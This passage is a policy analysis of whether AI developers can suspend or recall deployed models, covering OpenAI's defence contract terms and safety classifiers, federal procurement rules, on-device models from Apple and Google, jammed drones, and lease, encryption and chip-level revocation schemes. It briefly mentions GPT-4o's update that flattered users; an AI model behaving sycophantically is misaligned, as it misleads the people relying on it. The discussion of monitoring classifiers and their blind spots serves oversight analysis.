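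A *limit on use* bars the customer from using the system for certain purposes. For example, OpenAI's contract provides that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". A *right to suspend* lets the supplier interrupt the service while the two sides settle a problem. The General Services Administration (GSA) mostly rules this out in its standard commercial terms, which say a supplier may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend" the government's rights unless the contract allows it.

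A supplier may also have a *right to terminate*, which ends the arrangement permanently. OpenAI claims to have one, saying "we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms". The government has much stronger rights, since its standard terms let it end a contract "for its sole convenience" and require a contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" during a dispute. Whether a model stops after a breach depends far more on who may suspend or terminate than on the limits on use that public argument about defence AI has mostly addressed.

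### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. It defended the deal the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes parts of the contract. The company named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

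The published clauses are narrower than the red lines and require human control only where another rule does. The Department may use the system for "all lawful purposes", nearly the wording of the January memorandum. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or take over high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a person.

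The Department might be able to loosen the limits by rewriting its own policy. OpenAI says the contract guards against this by referring to the laws and policies "as they exist today", but the published text only partly supports this. It cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department's policy on autonomous weapons, but in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without giving a date. The difference matters because Trump told the Department in June to update the directive within 90 days. If OpenAI is right, the limits in its contract would stay the same even if the updated directive is looser.

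The surveillance clause at first prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that agencies may lawfully buy huge amounts of personal data from brokers, and that using AI to analyse it could amount to mass surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI published two additional paragraphs that the Department had accepted. They prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data. That closes the gap Jain described, though it is arguable whether "deliberate" covers analysts who collect Americans' data while looking for foreigners.

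OpenAI also said the Department had affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services. Altman wrote that serving them would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Neither added paragraph contains this assurance, so it may not bind the Department.

### What OpenAI could see and stop

OpenAI relies at least as much on how it deploys its models as on these clauses. The models run only in the cloud, and OpenAI runs the *safety stack*, the filters and monitoring around them. OpenAI says it does not provide models without safety training or put models on *edge devices*, which are computers in the field, such as one inside a drone. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. The company says these arrangements will let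 it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, partly by running and updating *classifiers*, programs that check text for signs of forbidden use.

If that description is accurate, OpenAI has far more control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The difference comes from the safeguards, which OpenAI says it operates itself, and not from cloud hosting, since Claude Gov also ran in a cloud.

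Even so, classifiers can verify only part of what OpenAI promises. One might catch a request to list the Americans who attended a protest. It would have difficulty classifying a file of phone locations if the prompt didn't show whose phones they were, and it can't detect whether an officer reviewed a list of targets after the model produced it. OpenAI's engineers might know, if they were working on that project. Fortune also noted that OpenAI was still planning to build some of the technical safeguards.

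OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on an edge device, and the contract excludes edge deployment. The argument is strong for a drone that must keep working when an enemy jams its radio link. But a drone with a working link could take instructions from a model in the cloud, so the exclusion makes it harder to use the model in such weapons but does not prevent it.

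It is odd that the Department accepted these terms. On 28 February OpenAI advertised that it kept "full discretion" over safeguards it could update on a live military system. In a memorandum two days later, Emil Michael called Anthropic a risk because it supposedly held similar power over Claude. The Department may have trusted OpenAI more, or parts of the contract that OpenAI has not published may limit its discretion more than the company suggested.

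OpenAI has published two sentences about what would follow a breach. It wrote that it could terminate the contract, "as with any contract", and that it doesn't expect to need to. The comparison is wrong for most federal contracts, whose standard terms let the government, but not the supplier, terminate. OpenAI may well have negotiated an exception, but it has not published one. Nor has it published any right to suspend the service, any notice period or any procedure for deciding whether a breach has taken place.

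### Would these safeguards bind the Department?

Critics complained from the start that they couldn't check OpenAI's claims. The Intercept (2026) wrote in March that the company had released only snippets of the contract and was asking the public to trust it, Trump and Hegseth. Katrina Mulligan, an OpenAI executive, had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, but The Intercept reported that she later told a critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you".

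The Intercept then sued for the documents and obtained more than 400 pages, which it described in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The documents support OpenAI's claim about its engineers, who can work in combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings". The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of an amendment dated 27 February. That section might give OpenAI the power to monitor and intervene, or it might make OpenAI's safeguards subject to the Department's approval.

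Another of the documents included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that the Department proposed this in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the final agreement does not contain it. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, gives reasons to doubt this account. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, none of the released documents was marked as a draft, and a government lawyer first confirmed that this one was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The dispute is hard to settle from outside, but even by OpenAI's account the Department wanted a model that would rarely refuse requests.

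In response to the September reports, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the signed agreement prohibits use "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and uses that cross the other red lines. His summary leaves out the exceptions in the published clauses. OpenAI's technical safeguards are a better answer, since a filter that blocks a request works immediately and doesn't depend on how a judge reads "deliberate". But this is true only if the Department can't order OpenAI to change the filter, and outsiders can't tell whether it can without seeing the blacked-out section.

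### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Much less is public about OpenAI's competitors. xAI agreed on 23 February that the military could use its model Grok on classified systems for "all lawful uses". On 1 May the Pentagon announced a group of classified-network deals, and the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) noted that Google's deal had become known earlier that week. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* now lists eight companies: SpaceX (which bought xAI in February), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All the agreements cover "lawful operational use". The announcement does not include any company's limits on use or its rights to suspend or terminate the agreement.

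The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received about Google and xAI. This is weak evidence that the companies have no such terms, because the government had released their July 2025 prototype agreements, worth up to $200 million each, but not yet their classified-network agreements.

How a model is delivered may matter more than the missing clauses. Enforcing a right to suspend on Google's air-gapped platform would depend on the people operating the site. Such a right would be useless against a customer that had downloaded Nvidia's open weights.

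Outsiders can infer little about a contract's protections from good relations between the parties, as Anthropic's earlier contract shows. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wondered how much of Anthropic's protection came from the contract and how much from the company's ability to walk away if unhappy.

### Rules that keep a supplier working

Most federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Its standard disputes clause, FAR 52.233-1, requires a contractor to keep working until a dispute is resolved and to comply with the contracting officer's decision. That officer works for the agency, so the contractor must follow the agency's reading of the contract until a board or court overturns it. The rule is sensible because it prevents a supplier from withholding an army's fuel over a disputed invoice.

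The clause's basic version covers only disputes "arising under" the contract, roughly those for which another clause provides a remedy. An alternate version also covers disputes "relating to" the contract, which include ordinary claims of breach. If an AI supplier's use limits were broken and the contract gave no specific remedy, the supplier could therefore have more freedom to stop work under the basic version. Courts have sometimes excused contractors that stopped work after a serious breach by the government, but a contractor that stops after misjudging the breach is itself in default.

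GSA gives suppliers less room to cut off service. Under GSAR 552.212-4, its version of the government's terms for commercial products, a supplier that believes an agency has broken a licence must pursue a legal claim "while continuing performance". GSA wrote this to override software companies' click-through terms, many of which let the company cut off a customer at will. The GSA terms could cover much AI. On 27 October, GSA and Anthropic announced discounted access to Claude for government bodies, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

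The same rules may not govern OpenAI's defence agreement. When the Pentagon announced the original award in June 2025, it described the agreement as an "other transaction", a type used for prototypes that falls outside most of the FAR. The parties to such an agreement can write their own terms on disputes, suspension and termination. They might have given OpenAI a right to stop work that ordinary contractors don't have, or copied the duty to continue word for word.

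GSA also spent much of 2026 drafting a clause specifically for AI. Its March version required suppliers to grant an irrevocable licence for any lawful government purpose, as Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* explains. If the agency already holds a copy of the model, the company loses the right to demand that the agency stop using it. The licence doesn't by itself oblige the company to keep its servers running.

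Industry objected, and GSA softened the clause in June. Under the revised draft, the government's licence would cover only the purposes and work defined in each contract, and suppliers would not have to disclose their weights, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, effective 19 October. It applies to GSA purchases of language models that handle government data, so it does not cover agreements the Pentagon makes directly.

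Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists duties that could slow a recall. A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before replacing a model, though separate rules cover emergency changes. When a developer retires a model, the contractor must report this within five business days and try to provide the successor. OpenAI fixed GPT-4o's flattery within days. To act that quickly on a similar fault, a contractor would need to qualify for the emergency rules.

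Trump went further for national-security systems. On 5 June he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires agencies to ensure that no company has "the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that personnel depend on. It also forbids material changes without the government's knowledge and approval, though the wording leaves unclear whether approval would also permit a company to disable a system. The memorandum restricts what a supplier is able to do, so a promise not to use an off switch would not be enough. Read literally, it conflicts with any service the supplier hosts.

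The memorandum also directs agencies to terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as targeting companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text doesn't quite go that far, since a company could set limits in a contract without being able to disable anything, but few suppliers will want to risk termination by setting such limits.

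The procedure is much clearer when an agency complains about a supplier. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reported that in October the Pentagon issued contract language requiring suppliers to respond within 15 business days to a notice that a model's output seems biased. The White House budget office wants such terms "to support termination of the contract for default" if a supplier refuses to fix the problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. OpenAI has published no comparable procedure for a complaint against the Pentagon.

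### One breach, worked through

Suppose an Army unit buys phone-location records from a data broker and uses OpenAI's model to trace Americans who attended a protest. The March amendment prohibits this, but OpenAI has to discover it before it can act, through a classifier or an engineer who recognises the project. The details are classified, so the engineer can discuss them only with cleared colleagues, and OpenAI can't take them to the press. When OpenAI objects, the Department replies that the unit was looking for a foreign agent and tracked the Americans only incidentally.

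While the two sides argue, OpenAI could update its filters to block this kind of request. If the contract gives it the discretion it claims, the tracking would stop within hours and everyone else could keep using the model. OpenAI can use its contractual right to stop the model, at least for this purpose, because it also operates the filters. The unit might continue the tracking with another supplier's model.

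Suspending the whole service would be much riskier. OpenAI could probably do it, but if the agreement includes a duty to keep performing, the Department could terminate for default and charge OpenAI for the extra cost of a replacement. Replacement is slow. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was still moving classified work off Claude. The government might also invoke the Defense Production Act to compel OpenAI to continue, as Hegseth threatened to do with Anthropic.

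OpenAI would also have to consider that it could be designated a supply-chain risk. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade associations warned that if an agency can respond to a contract dispute with such a designation, technology companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk. Companies that stay will probably hesitate to use any suspension rights they have.

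OpenAI's safest course would be to keep the service running and file a claim, but it would probably recover very little. Damages for breach of contract compensate a supplier for its own losses, and the Department has been paying its bills. The protesters suffered the harm, but they are not parties to the contract. Courts that hear contract claims against the government mostly award money and seldom order an agency to stop what it is doing.

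If the Department held its own copy of the model, OpenAI would be unlikely to learn of the tracking. If it did, it could terminate the licence, but the copy would keep running. Even a successful copyright claim wouldn't stop it, because federal law limits the remedy against the government to money.

| Who runs the model, and on what terms | What OpenAI can do about the tracking | Does the tracking stop? |
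|---|---|---|
| OpenAI runs the safeguards and may change them freely | Block the requests | Yes, within hours, on OpenAI's model |
| OpenAI runs the service but must keep performing during a dispute | Claim damages, or stop anyway and risk default | Only if OpenAI takes the risk |
| The Department runs its own copy | End the licence and claim damages | No |

A better contract would let the supplier block a disputed use immediately but require it to keep everything else running. A security-cleared arbitrator would then have to settle the disagreement within days. O'Brien and colleagues similarly advise listing deployment corrections as permitted actions. The Pentagon would dislike giving any company even this power over a military system. But a commander would lose only the disputed use for a few days, and would no longer have to fear that the supplier might shut everything down.

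## Models that run on phones, computers and vehicles

OpenAI says it will not put its models on edge devices for the Pentagon. Apple and Google routinely put models on their customers' phones and computers. They have kept more control over those copies than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, because they also run the software that updates the devices. A developer loses control of an on-device model when someone else runs the updates or the device stops receiving them.

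Google's *Gemini Nano*, a guide for app makers, recommends on-device models for privacy, low cost, offline use and lack of network delay. A translation app can work on a plane, for example, and its maker doesn't pay for server time to answer each request. The model does use the user's battery and storage (AI Engineer, 2026). Apple's pricing suggests that the saving on servers is substantial, since the company sets daily limits on some features that use its servers and plans to charge for extra use.

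This privacy limits the developer's oversight. Google can replace Gemini Nano but can't see what people do with it, because AICore, the part of Android that runs the model, keeps no record of requests or answers. Google's safety filters also run on the phone. They can block a request but presumably don't alert anyone at Google.

### Apple's on-device models

Apple Intelligence, Apple's collection of AI features, uses two on-device language models. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, for the most powerful devices, has 20 billion. The larger model fits on a phone because the device keeps the weights in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion of them at a time. Apple built its latest models in collaboration with Google, but only Apple updates the iPhone's operating system, so Google could not correct the models on iPhones without Apple's help.

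Apple's current models come with version 27 of its operating systems, which reached users in September 2026. They take up to 14 gigabytes on the newest devices and up to 8 on most others, and each device removes the older models as it downloads the new ones. The model had already changed in February with version 26.4, and Apple's *Foundation Models updates* tells app makers to retest their prompts after each change. App makers seem to have no way to keep the old model. A reply in the Apple developer forum thread *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* says that Apple mentioned no such option in its sessions for developers.

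Users can keep the old model by not updating. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* includes sample code that sends one prompt to devices on version 26.4 or later and another to those on 26.0 to 26.3. An iPhone that stays offline, or is too old for further updates, would keep running its current model. Apple may be able to correct a model without a full system update. Neowin's *You can reclaim up to 7GB iPhone storage by disabling Apple Intelligence* reported, before iOS 27, that a component called MobileAsset could download and update the model files separately.

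Apple's guides don't mention a way to turn off the models remotely, but Apple can disable features that depend on them. Apple Intelligence does not currently work on devices bought in mainland China. Apple says existing owners of these devices will be able to activate it once the company has met the regulatory requirements.

In December 2024 the BBC complained that an iPhone summary of its news alerts had falsely said that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple suspended summaries for news apps in iOS 18.3, released on 27 January 2025, about six weeks after the complaint. Apple's correction was much slower than OpenAI's reversal of the GPT-4o update, and it reached only people who installed iOS 18.3.

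Users have lost some control. iOS 26 has a single switch for Apple Intelligence, but in iOS 27 people have to turn features off one by one, as Engadget's *How to disable or restrict your iPhone's Apple Intelligence features* explains. Dormann (2026) complained that the update turned features back on for people who had disabled them. Turning the features off doesn't delete the models. Engadget's *How much storage does Apple Intelligence use on your iPhone?* recommends working around this by setting Siri to a different variety of English from the phone's.

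Mac owners can block Apple's model downloads more thoroughly. *Mandatory Apple Intelligence* (Tsai, 2026) describes a tool that deletes the models and makes later downloads fail by redirecting them to the user's own machine. Employers can block individual features on devices they manage, according to an Apple product manager in *Apple Intelligence Management*, but they can't allow only on-device features.

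Tsai also quotes the blogger John Gruber, who says that some institutions with rules against AI will not install macOS 27 until they can remove Apple Intelligence. Apple gets its models onto devices quickly by tying them to the operating system. But this also gives people who don't want AI a reason to refuse the updates that Apple relies on to correct its models.

### Gemini Nano on Android and in Chrome

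On Android, AICore downloads Gemini Nano, keeps it up to date and runs it on request for any app. AICore has no direct internet access, so it fetches models through a separate program, Private Compute Services, whose code Google has published to let outsiders check what it sends. Google used to distribute AICore as an ordinary Play Store app, but jetstream.blog reported that Google moved it in June 2026 to the group of system components that Android needs to function properly.

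The phone keeps the old model for up to three days after an update, according to Google's *About Android AICore*, and can switch back immediately if the new one causes an error. This protects against a model that crashes, but probably not against a problem like GPT-4o's sycophancy, because a model that flatters its users still runs normally. Google would have to notice such a problem some other way and send out the earlier version as a new update of several gigabytes.

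Gemini Nano works in airplane mode, so a phone that never reconnects keeps its current model. A user can also refuse the model altogether. When a writer for Android Authority disabled AICore in a phone's settings, some features were greyed out.

Google also puts Gemini Nano in the desktop version of its Chrome browser. The download usually starts when a website first uses one of Chrome's built-in AI functions. Chrome tests the computer's graphics processor to choose between versions with about 2 billion and 4 billion parameters (Google, *Understand built-in model management in Chrome*, 2025). 9to5Google (2026) found that the model took up 4 gigabytes in a file called "weights.bin".

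Chrome checks for a new model each time it starts, downloads the whole model in the background and swaps it in without a restart. Thomas Steiner of Google told a developer, in a discussion started by Ellis (2025), that users won't know when this has happened. This is close to ideal for correcting a dangerous fault, because millions of people don't have to agree to install the fix. But a bad update would spread just as fast, as with GPT-4o.

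Chrome can also delete the model, even while a website is using it. It does so when the disk is nearly full, when an employer's policy disables the feature, or when the user has not met Google's conditions, which may include using the model, for 30 days. Google designed the 30-day rule to save space, but it shows that software can remove a model without an instruction. Leases, which a later section covers, use a similar timer to enforce a developer's permission.

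Google could probably also disable the model quickly. Chrome regularly fetches settings that let Google switch off features without releasing a new version. An offline browser would not receive these settings.

For a long time, users had less control over the model in Chrome than Google did. In October 2025, a user complained in *How to disable the browser from downloading model files* that Chrome kept restoring the model after he deleted it (vvanglro hulk, 2025). Steiner replied that there was no way to prevent this. Google says that in February 2026 it began rolling out a setting that removes the model and stops further downloads.

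All of this applies only to the copy that Chrome manages. A user who finds the weights file can duplicate it, and Google's updates would not affect the duplicate. Few people have much reason to do this, though, because Google gives away closely related models.

### An open model inside somebody else's app

Chou and Chang (2026), in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, write that Gemma 4, Google's latest family of open-weight models, is the foundation for the next Gemini Nano. The faster version of Gemini Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4 E2B and the more capable version on E4B, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026). An app maker can therefore call Gemini Nano through AICore, or build almost the same model, Gemma, into its own app and manage it itself.

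Suppose Google discovers that E2B gives dangerous medical advice. It can train a corrected Gemini Nano 4 and send it to every connected phone that uses AICore. But if a health app contains its own copy of E2B, Google can only publish corrected weights and hope that the app maker adopts them. The app maker can release an update through the app store, or it may have designed the app to check a server each time it opens and stop using any model listed there as withdrawn. Apple recommends a similar check for prompts, so that an app maker can quickly undo a bad one. If the user is offline, the app will rely on whatever it last downloaded.

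An emergency response therefore depends on the app maker, which may be a small company that knows little about the model, or may have gone out of business. If it has, the owner of the phone's operating system might still be able to act. In June 2010 Google remotely deleted two apps, which a security researcher had published as an experiment, from users' phones. Google could do the same to a dangerous health app, but as the owner of Android, not as the developer of Gemma. Alibaba would have no such power if the app contained one of its Qwen models.

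App makers that rely on a managed model can't refuse a correction. Apple has let them train *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that specialise its on-device model for a particular task. Each adapter takes about 160 megabytes and works with only one version of the model. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, the last version of the training software does not work with the version 27 systems. A clinic that had built its app on an adapter would lose that specialisation on every device that updated to version 27, whereas a clinic that fine-tunes an open model can keep its old version indefinitely.

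Memory limits also favour the managed models. *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* argues that many app makers can't practically include their own models, because good models are large and phones have little memory to spare. This gives Apple and Google more power over which models people use, but also lets them correct many apps at once.

### Cars that receive updates

Carmakers can change driving software after selling a car. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in the United States because its Autosteer feature did too little to keep drivers attentive. "Recall" here is the legal term for correcting a safety defect, and Tesla carried out most of the recall with a software update sent over the internet.

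In April 2024, after further crashes in updated cars, the US road-safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate. The regulator noted that part of the correction required the owner to opt in and that a driver could easily reverse it. Tesla had updated the cars remotely, but it still let the people whose behaviour the recall was meant to change decide whether to use part of the correction.

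A car's driving software also has to keep working when the car loses its connection, or it would fail in tunnels without a signal. To disable the software, the carmaker can wait until the car reconnects, which usually takes minutes, and a driver can take over in the meantime.

### Equipment built to work without a link

Military drones are harder to control because an enemy may jam the radio link, which prevents both the operator and the developer from sending commands. Many camera drones land or fly home when they lose their signal. This is a sensible safeguard for a hobbyist, but an enemy could stop an attack drone that did the same by jamming its signal.

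Manufacturers have responded to jamming by letting drones finish an attack by themselves. In July 2025 the software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits. The operator chooses the target, and the drone can keep following it after jamming cuts the link. The operator may then be unable to call off the attack.

The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, which OpenAI's contract cites, covered weapons that lose contact with their operators. It required autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else to stop or ask the operator for further instructions. A weapon that relied on an operator to select targets was not allowed to select new ones if it lost contact. A jammed drone can still follow these rules because they are stored on board.

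A time limit is probably the most dependable kind, since a clock needs no signal. Under a 1996 treaty, anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must be built so that at least 90 per cent destroy themselves within 30 days and, with a backup, no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. A small drone's battery sets an even shorter limit, usually less than an hour.

Jamming weakens an area limit because the drone needs its position to stay inside the area, and an enemy that jams the operator's link will often jam satellite navigation too. The drone can compare its camera images with a stored map, but this is harder in fog, at night or over a town that shelling has flattened. Restricting the drone to a target the operator has chosen depends on the software recognising that target correctly. A faulty recognition model could cause the drone to hit the wrong vehicle while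 its software still identifies that vehicle as the chosen target.

The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that governments limit how long, where and on what scale autonomous weapons operate, and that people be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. A jammed drone can satisfy the limits on time and place, but nobody can deactivate it. Russia and Ukraine have partly solved this problem with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect, so the operator stays in control until the end of the flight. However, the cable adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

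None of these limits lets the developer recall a faulty model. The model can't be replaced while a drone is flying, but before launch the army can load a corrected version from a laptop or a portable drive, as operators do with Google's air-gapped servers. The developer needs the army to cooperate, and the army has to find thousands of drones in depots and trenches. A unit under attack would probably keep using the drones it has unless the fault endangered its own soldiers more than having no drones would.

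## Technical means of revoking a model on customer hardware

*Revocation* means ending a customer's technical ability to run a copy of a model it already holds. A developer can't rely on sending the machine an instruction to stop, because an unwilling customer can unplug the network cable. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the only reliable remote off switch is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. They are writing about chips, but the argument applies equally well to models, since a clock can stop a model on a server that no signal reaches.

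### Licence checks and leases

The weakest mechanism is a software licence check. When the program that runs the model starts, it looks for a valid licence file or queries the developer's server to confirm that the customer may still use this version. Commercial software has used such checks for decades. The check is easy to bypass if the weights are an ordinary file, because the customer can load them into another program that has no check.

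A licence check is still worth having because many customers running a faulty model will be busy or unaware of the fault, and have no wish to defy the developer. A company that deliberately removes a check will also struggle to claim that it misunderstood its licence.

A check at start-up can't stop a program that never restarts. A *lease* deals with this by letting the program run for a fixed period, after which it stops unless it has obtained a new lease. Many organisations activate Windows in a similar way: activation lasts 180 days, and each computer tries to renew it every seven. However, the computers renew from a server on the organisation's own network, and a computer whose activation lapses mostly just displays warnings. To be able to recall a model, a developer would have to control the renewals itself and make the program stop when its lease expires.

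Suppose a machine has a 30-day lease to run a copy of a model and renews the lease only when it expires. If the developer revokes permission at a random moment, the copy keeps running until the current lease expires, which takes 15 days on average and 30 at most. A one-day lease cuts this to 12 hours on average and one day at most.

The shorter lease is riskier for legitimate users. If the connection or the developer's server fails for more than a day, a one-day lease will run out. A shorter failure also stops the model if it covers the moment of renewal. A six-hour outage has a one in four chance of interrupting a copy on a one-day lease, but less than 1 per cent with a 30-day lease.

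Renewing a lease early protects the user from outages but slows revocation. If a lease lasts *L* days and the machine renews it every *R* days, the copy keeps running through any outage shorter than *L* − *R* days. After the developer revokes the model, the copy runs for another *L* − *R*/2 days on average, and *L* days at most.

| Lease | Machine renews | Outage it can always survive | Average time running after revocation | Longest time |
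|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | When the lease runs out | None | 15 days | 30 days |
| 30 days | Every day | Up to 29 days | 29.5 days | 30 days |
| 1 day | When the lease runs out | None | 12 hours | 1 day |
| 1 day | Every hour | Up to 23 hours | 23.5 hours | 1 day |

No lease length removes the conflict, because a customer whose access has been revoked and a customer with a broken cable both stop receiving renewals. Google's half-hour limit for connected Gemini is very strict. A sensible developer would set the lease length according to the model's danger, with a short lease for a model that might help someone build a weapon and a long one for a model that transcribes a hospital's notes.

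A lease also needs a clock the customer can't turn back and a record the customer can't restore to an earlier state. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) stresses hardware guarantees against cloning, without which a customer might copy a machine along with its valid lease. Ordinary software can't provide these guarantees on a computer the customer administers.

### Encrypted weights and key release

A developer can instead deliver the weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine that will protect them. An ordinary computer has to decrypt files before it can use them, and its administrator can then read them from memory. *Confidential computing* prevents this. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) defines it as protecting data in use by doing the computation in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area like the one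 that hides Gemini's weights from customers. The environment must also support remote attestation, which is signed evidence of the software it is running. Google requires this evidence from connected Gemini.

Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process for a model on a customer's premises:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and prepares the software that will run them. It gives the key to a *key service*, along with rules for releasing it.
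2. The customer starts the software. The processor measures it by calculating a short code from its contents, which changes if anyone alters the software.
3. A verifier sends the machine a new random number. The processor signs a report containing this number and the measurements, and the graphics processor supplies evidence of its own. The random number prevents the customer from reusing an old report.
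4. The verifier compares the evidence with the approved values. It rejects unexpected software and disabled security features, among other things.
5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key into protected memory over a secure channel. The software decrypts the weights there and begins to answer requests.

The developer can require the software to repeat the check at intervals and to erase the key and the decrypted weights if the key service denies renewal. A customer who removed this requirement would change the software's measurement, and the key service would then withhold the key. A lease inside confidential computing is therefore much harder to evade than an ordinary licence check.

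Nvidia's description stops at the fifth step. Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* lists an "emergency disablement" that stops the release of keys, but this alone would not take the key back from a machine that already has it. A running copy could therefore continue until somebody restarted the server, and a customer that expected to lose access would avoid restarting it.

In Nvidia's design, the key service runs on the customer's premises so that a model can start when the internet is down. But if the customer disconnects the key service from the developer, the service may keep releasing keys under the old rules. The developer could prevent this by giving the rules an expiry date.

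Companies already sell most of this technology. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* uses a commercial key service from the security company Fortanix. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, as users of Nvidia's system for protecting weights on customers' premises. Fortanix's *Confidential AI for AI Model Owners* quotes an engineer at ElevenLabs, a speech-AI company, who says the system lets customers run ElevenLabs' models on their own servers. These accounts come from the suppliers, who present the technology as protection against theft. Nvidia compares it with hosted services and open weights on whether each protects the developer's intellectual property and the customer's data, but not on whether the developer can withdraw the model.

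Independent assessments are more cautious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes existing implementations as "likely limited", although the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them to pilot confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

Researchers are also working on stronger versions. *EnclaveX* (2026) presents a system that checks the individual AI program as well as its environment, and protects the program from administrators with access to that environment. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying licensed weights to the security hardware of a single device, so they won't work on another. This would prevent copying, but the developer would still need a lease to stop the model on the original device.

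### Limits built into the chip

The most ambitious proposals put the limit in the chip that runs the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes *offline licensing*, in which a licence works like a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computing. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or slows down until its operator gets a new licence. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a RAND version of the scheme would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its performance. RAND noted that this version resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks extra features on Intel's processors.

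*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a more detailed design, with thousands of small "security blocks" spread across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition. The block generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a licence for that number. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which falls by one with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the operation from working, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

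An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use only about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

The chip needs no clock because the allowance is a number of operations. But a customer who runs the chip only a tenth of the time can keep using it for ten times as long after revocation, so the lease calculation holds only for a chip in constant use.

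Recalling one model through a chip licence is also clumsy, because it stops everything else on the chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) considers a complete shutdown too drastic for many threats and proposes slowing AI work by degrees. Most AI developers don't make the chips their customers use, so they would need help from the chipmaker or whoever else issues the licences.

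Petrie and his co-authors make a more selective proposal, commissioned by Britain's research agency ARIA. They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. Developers could encrypt weights so that they run only on approved devices with the required safeguards switched on. The same hardware could also guarantee that a developer can never withdraw a foreign government's access to a model.

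Nobody sells AI chips with these controls. Petrie and colleagues expect that development could take several years, and older chips would remain in use long after that.

US legislation is closer to taking effect, but it targets smuggling. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether they had been illegally diverted. Rehman (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, that Congress was negotiating the bill as part of its annual defence legislation. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and could choose between methods such as inspections and location signals.

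The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could implement them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

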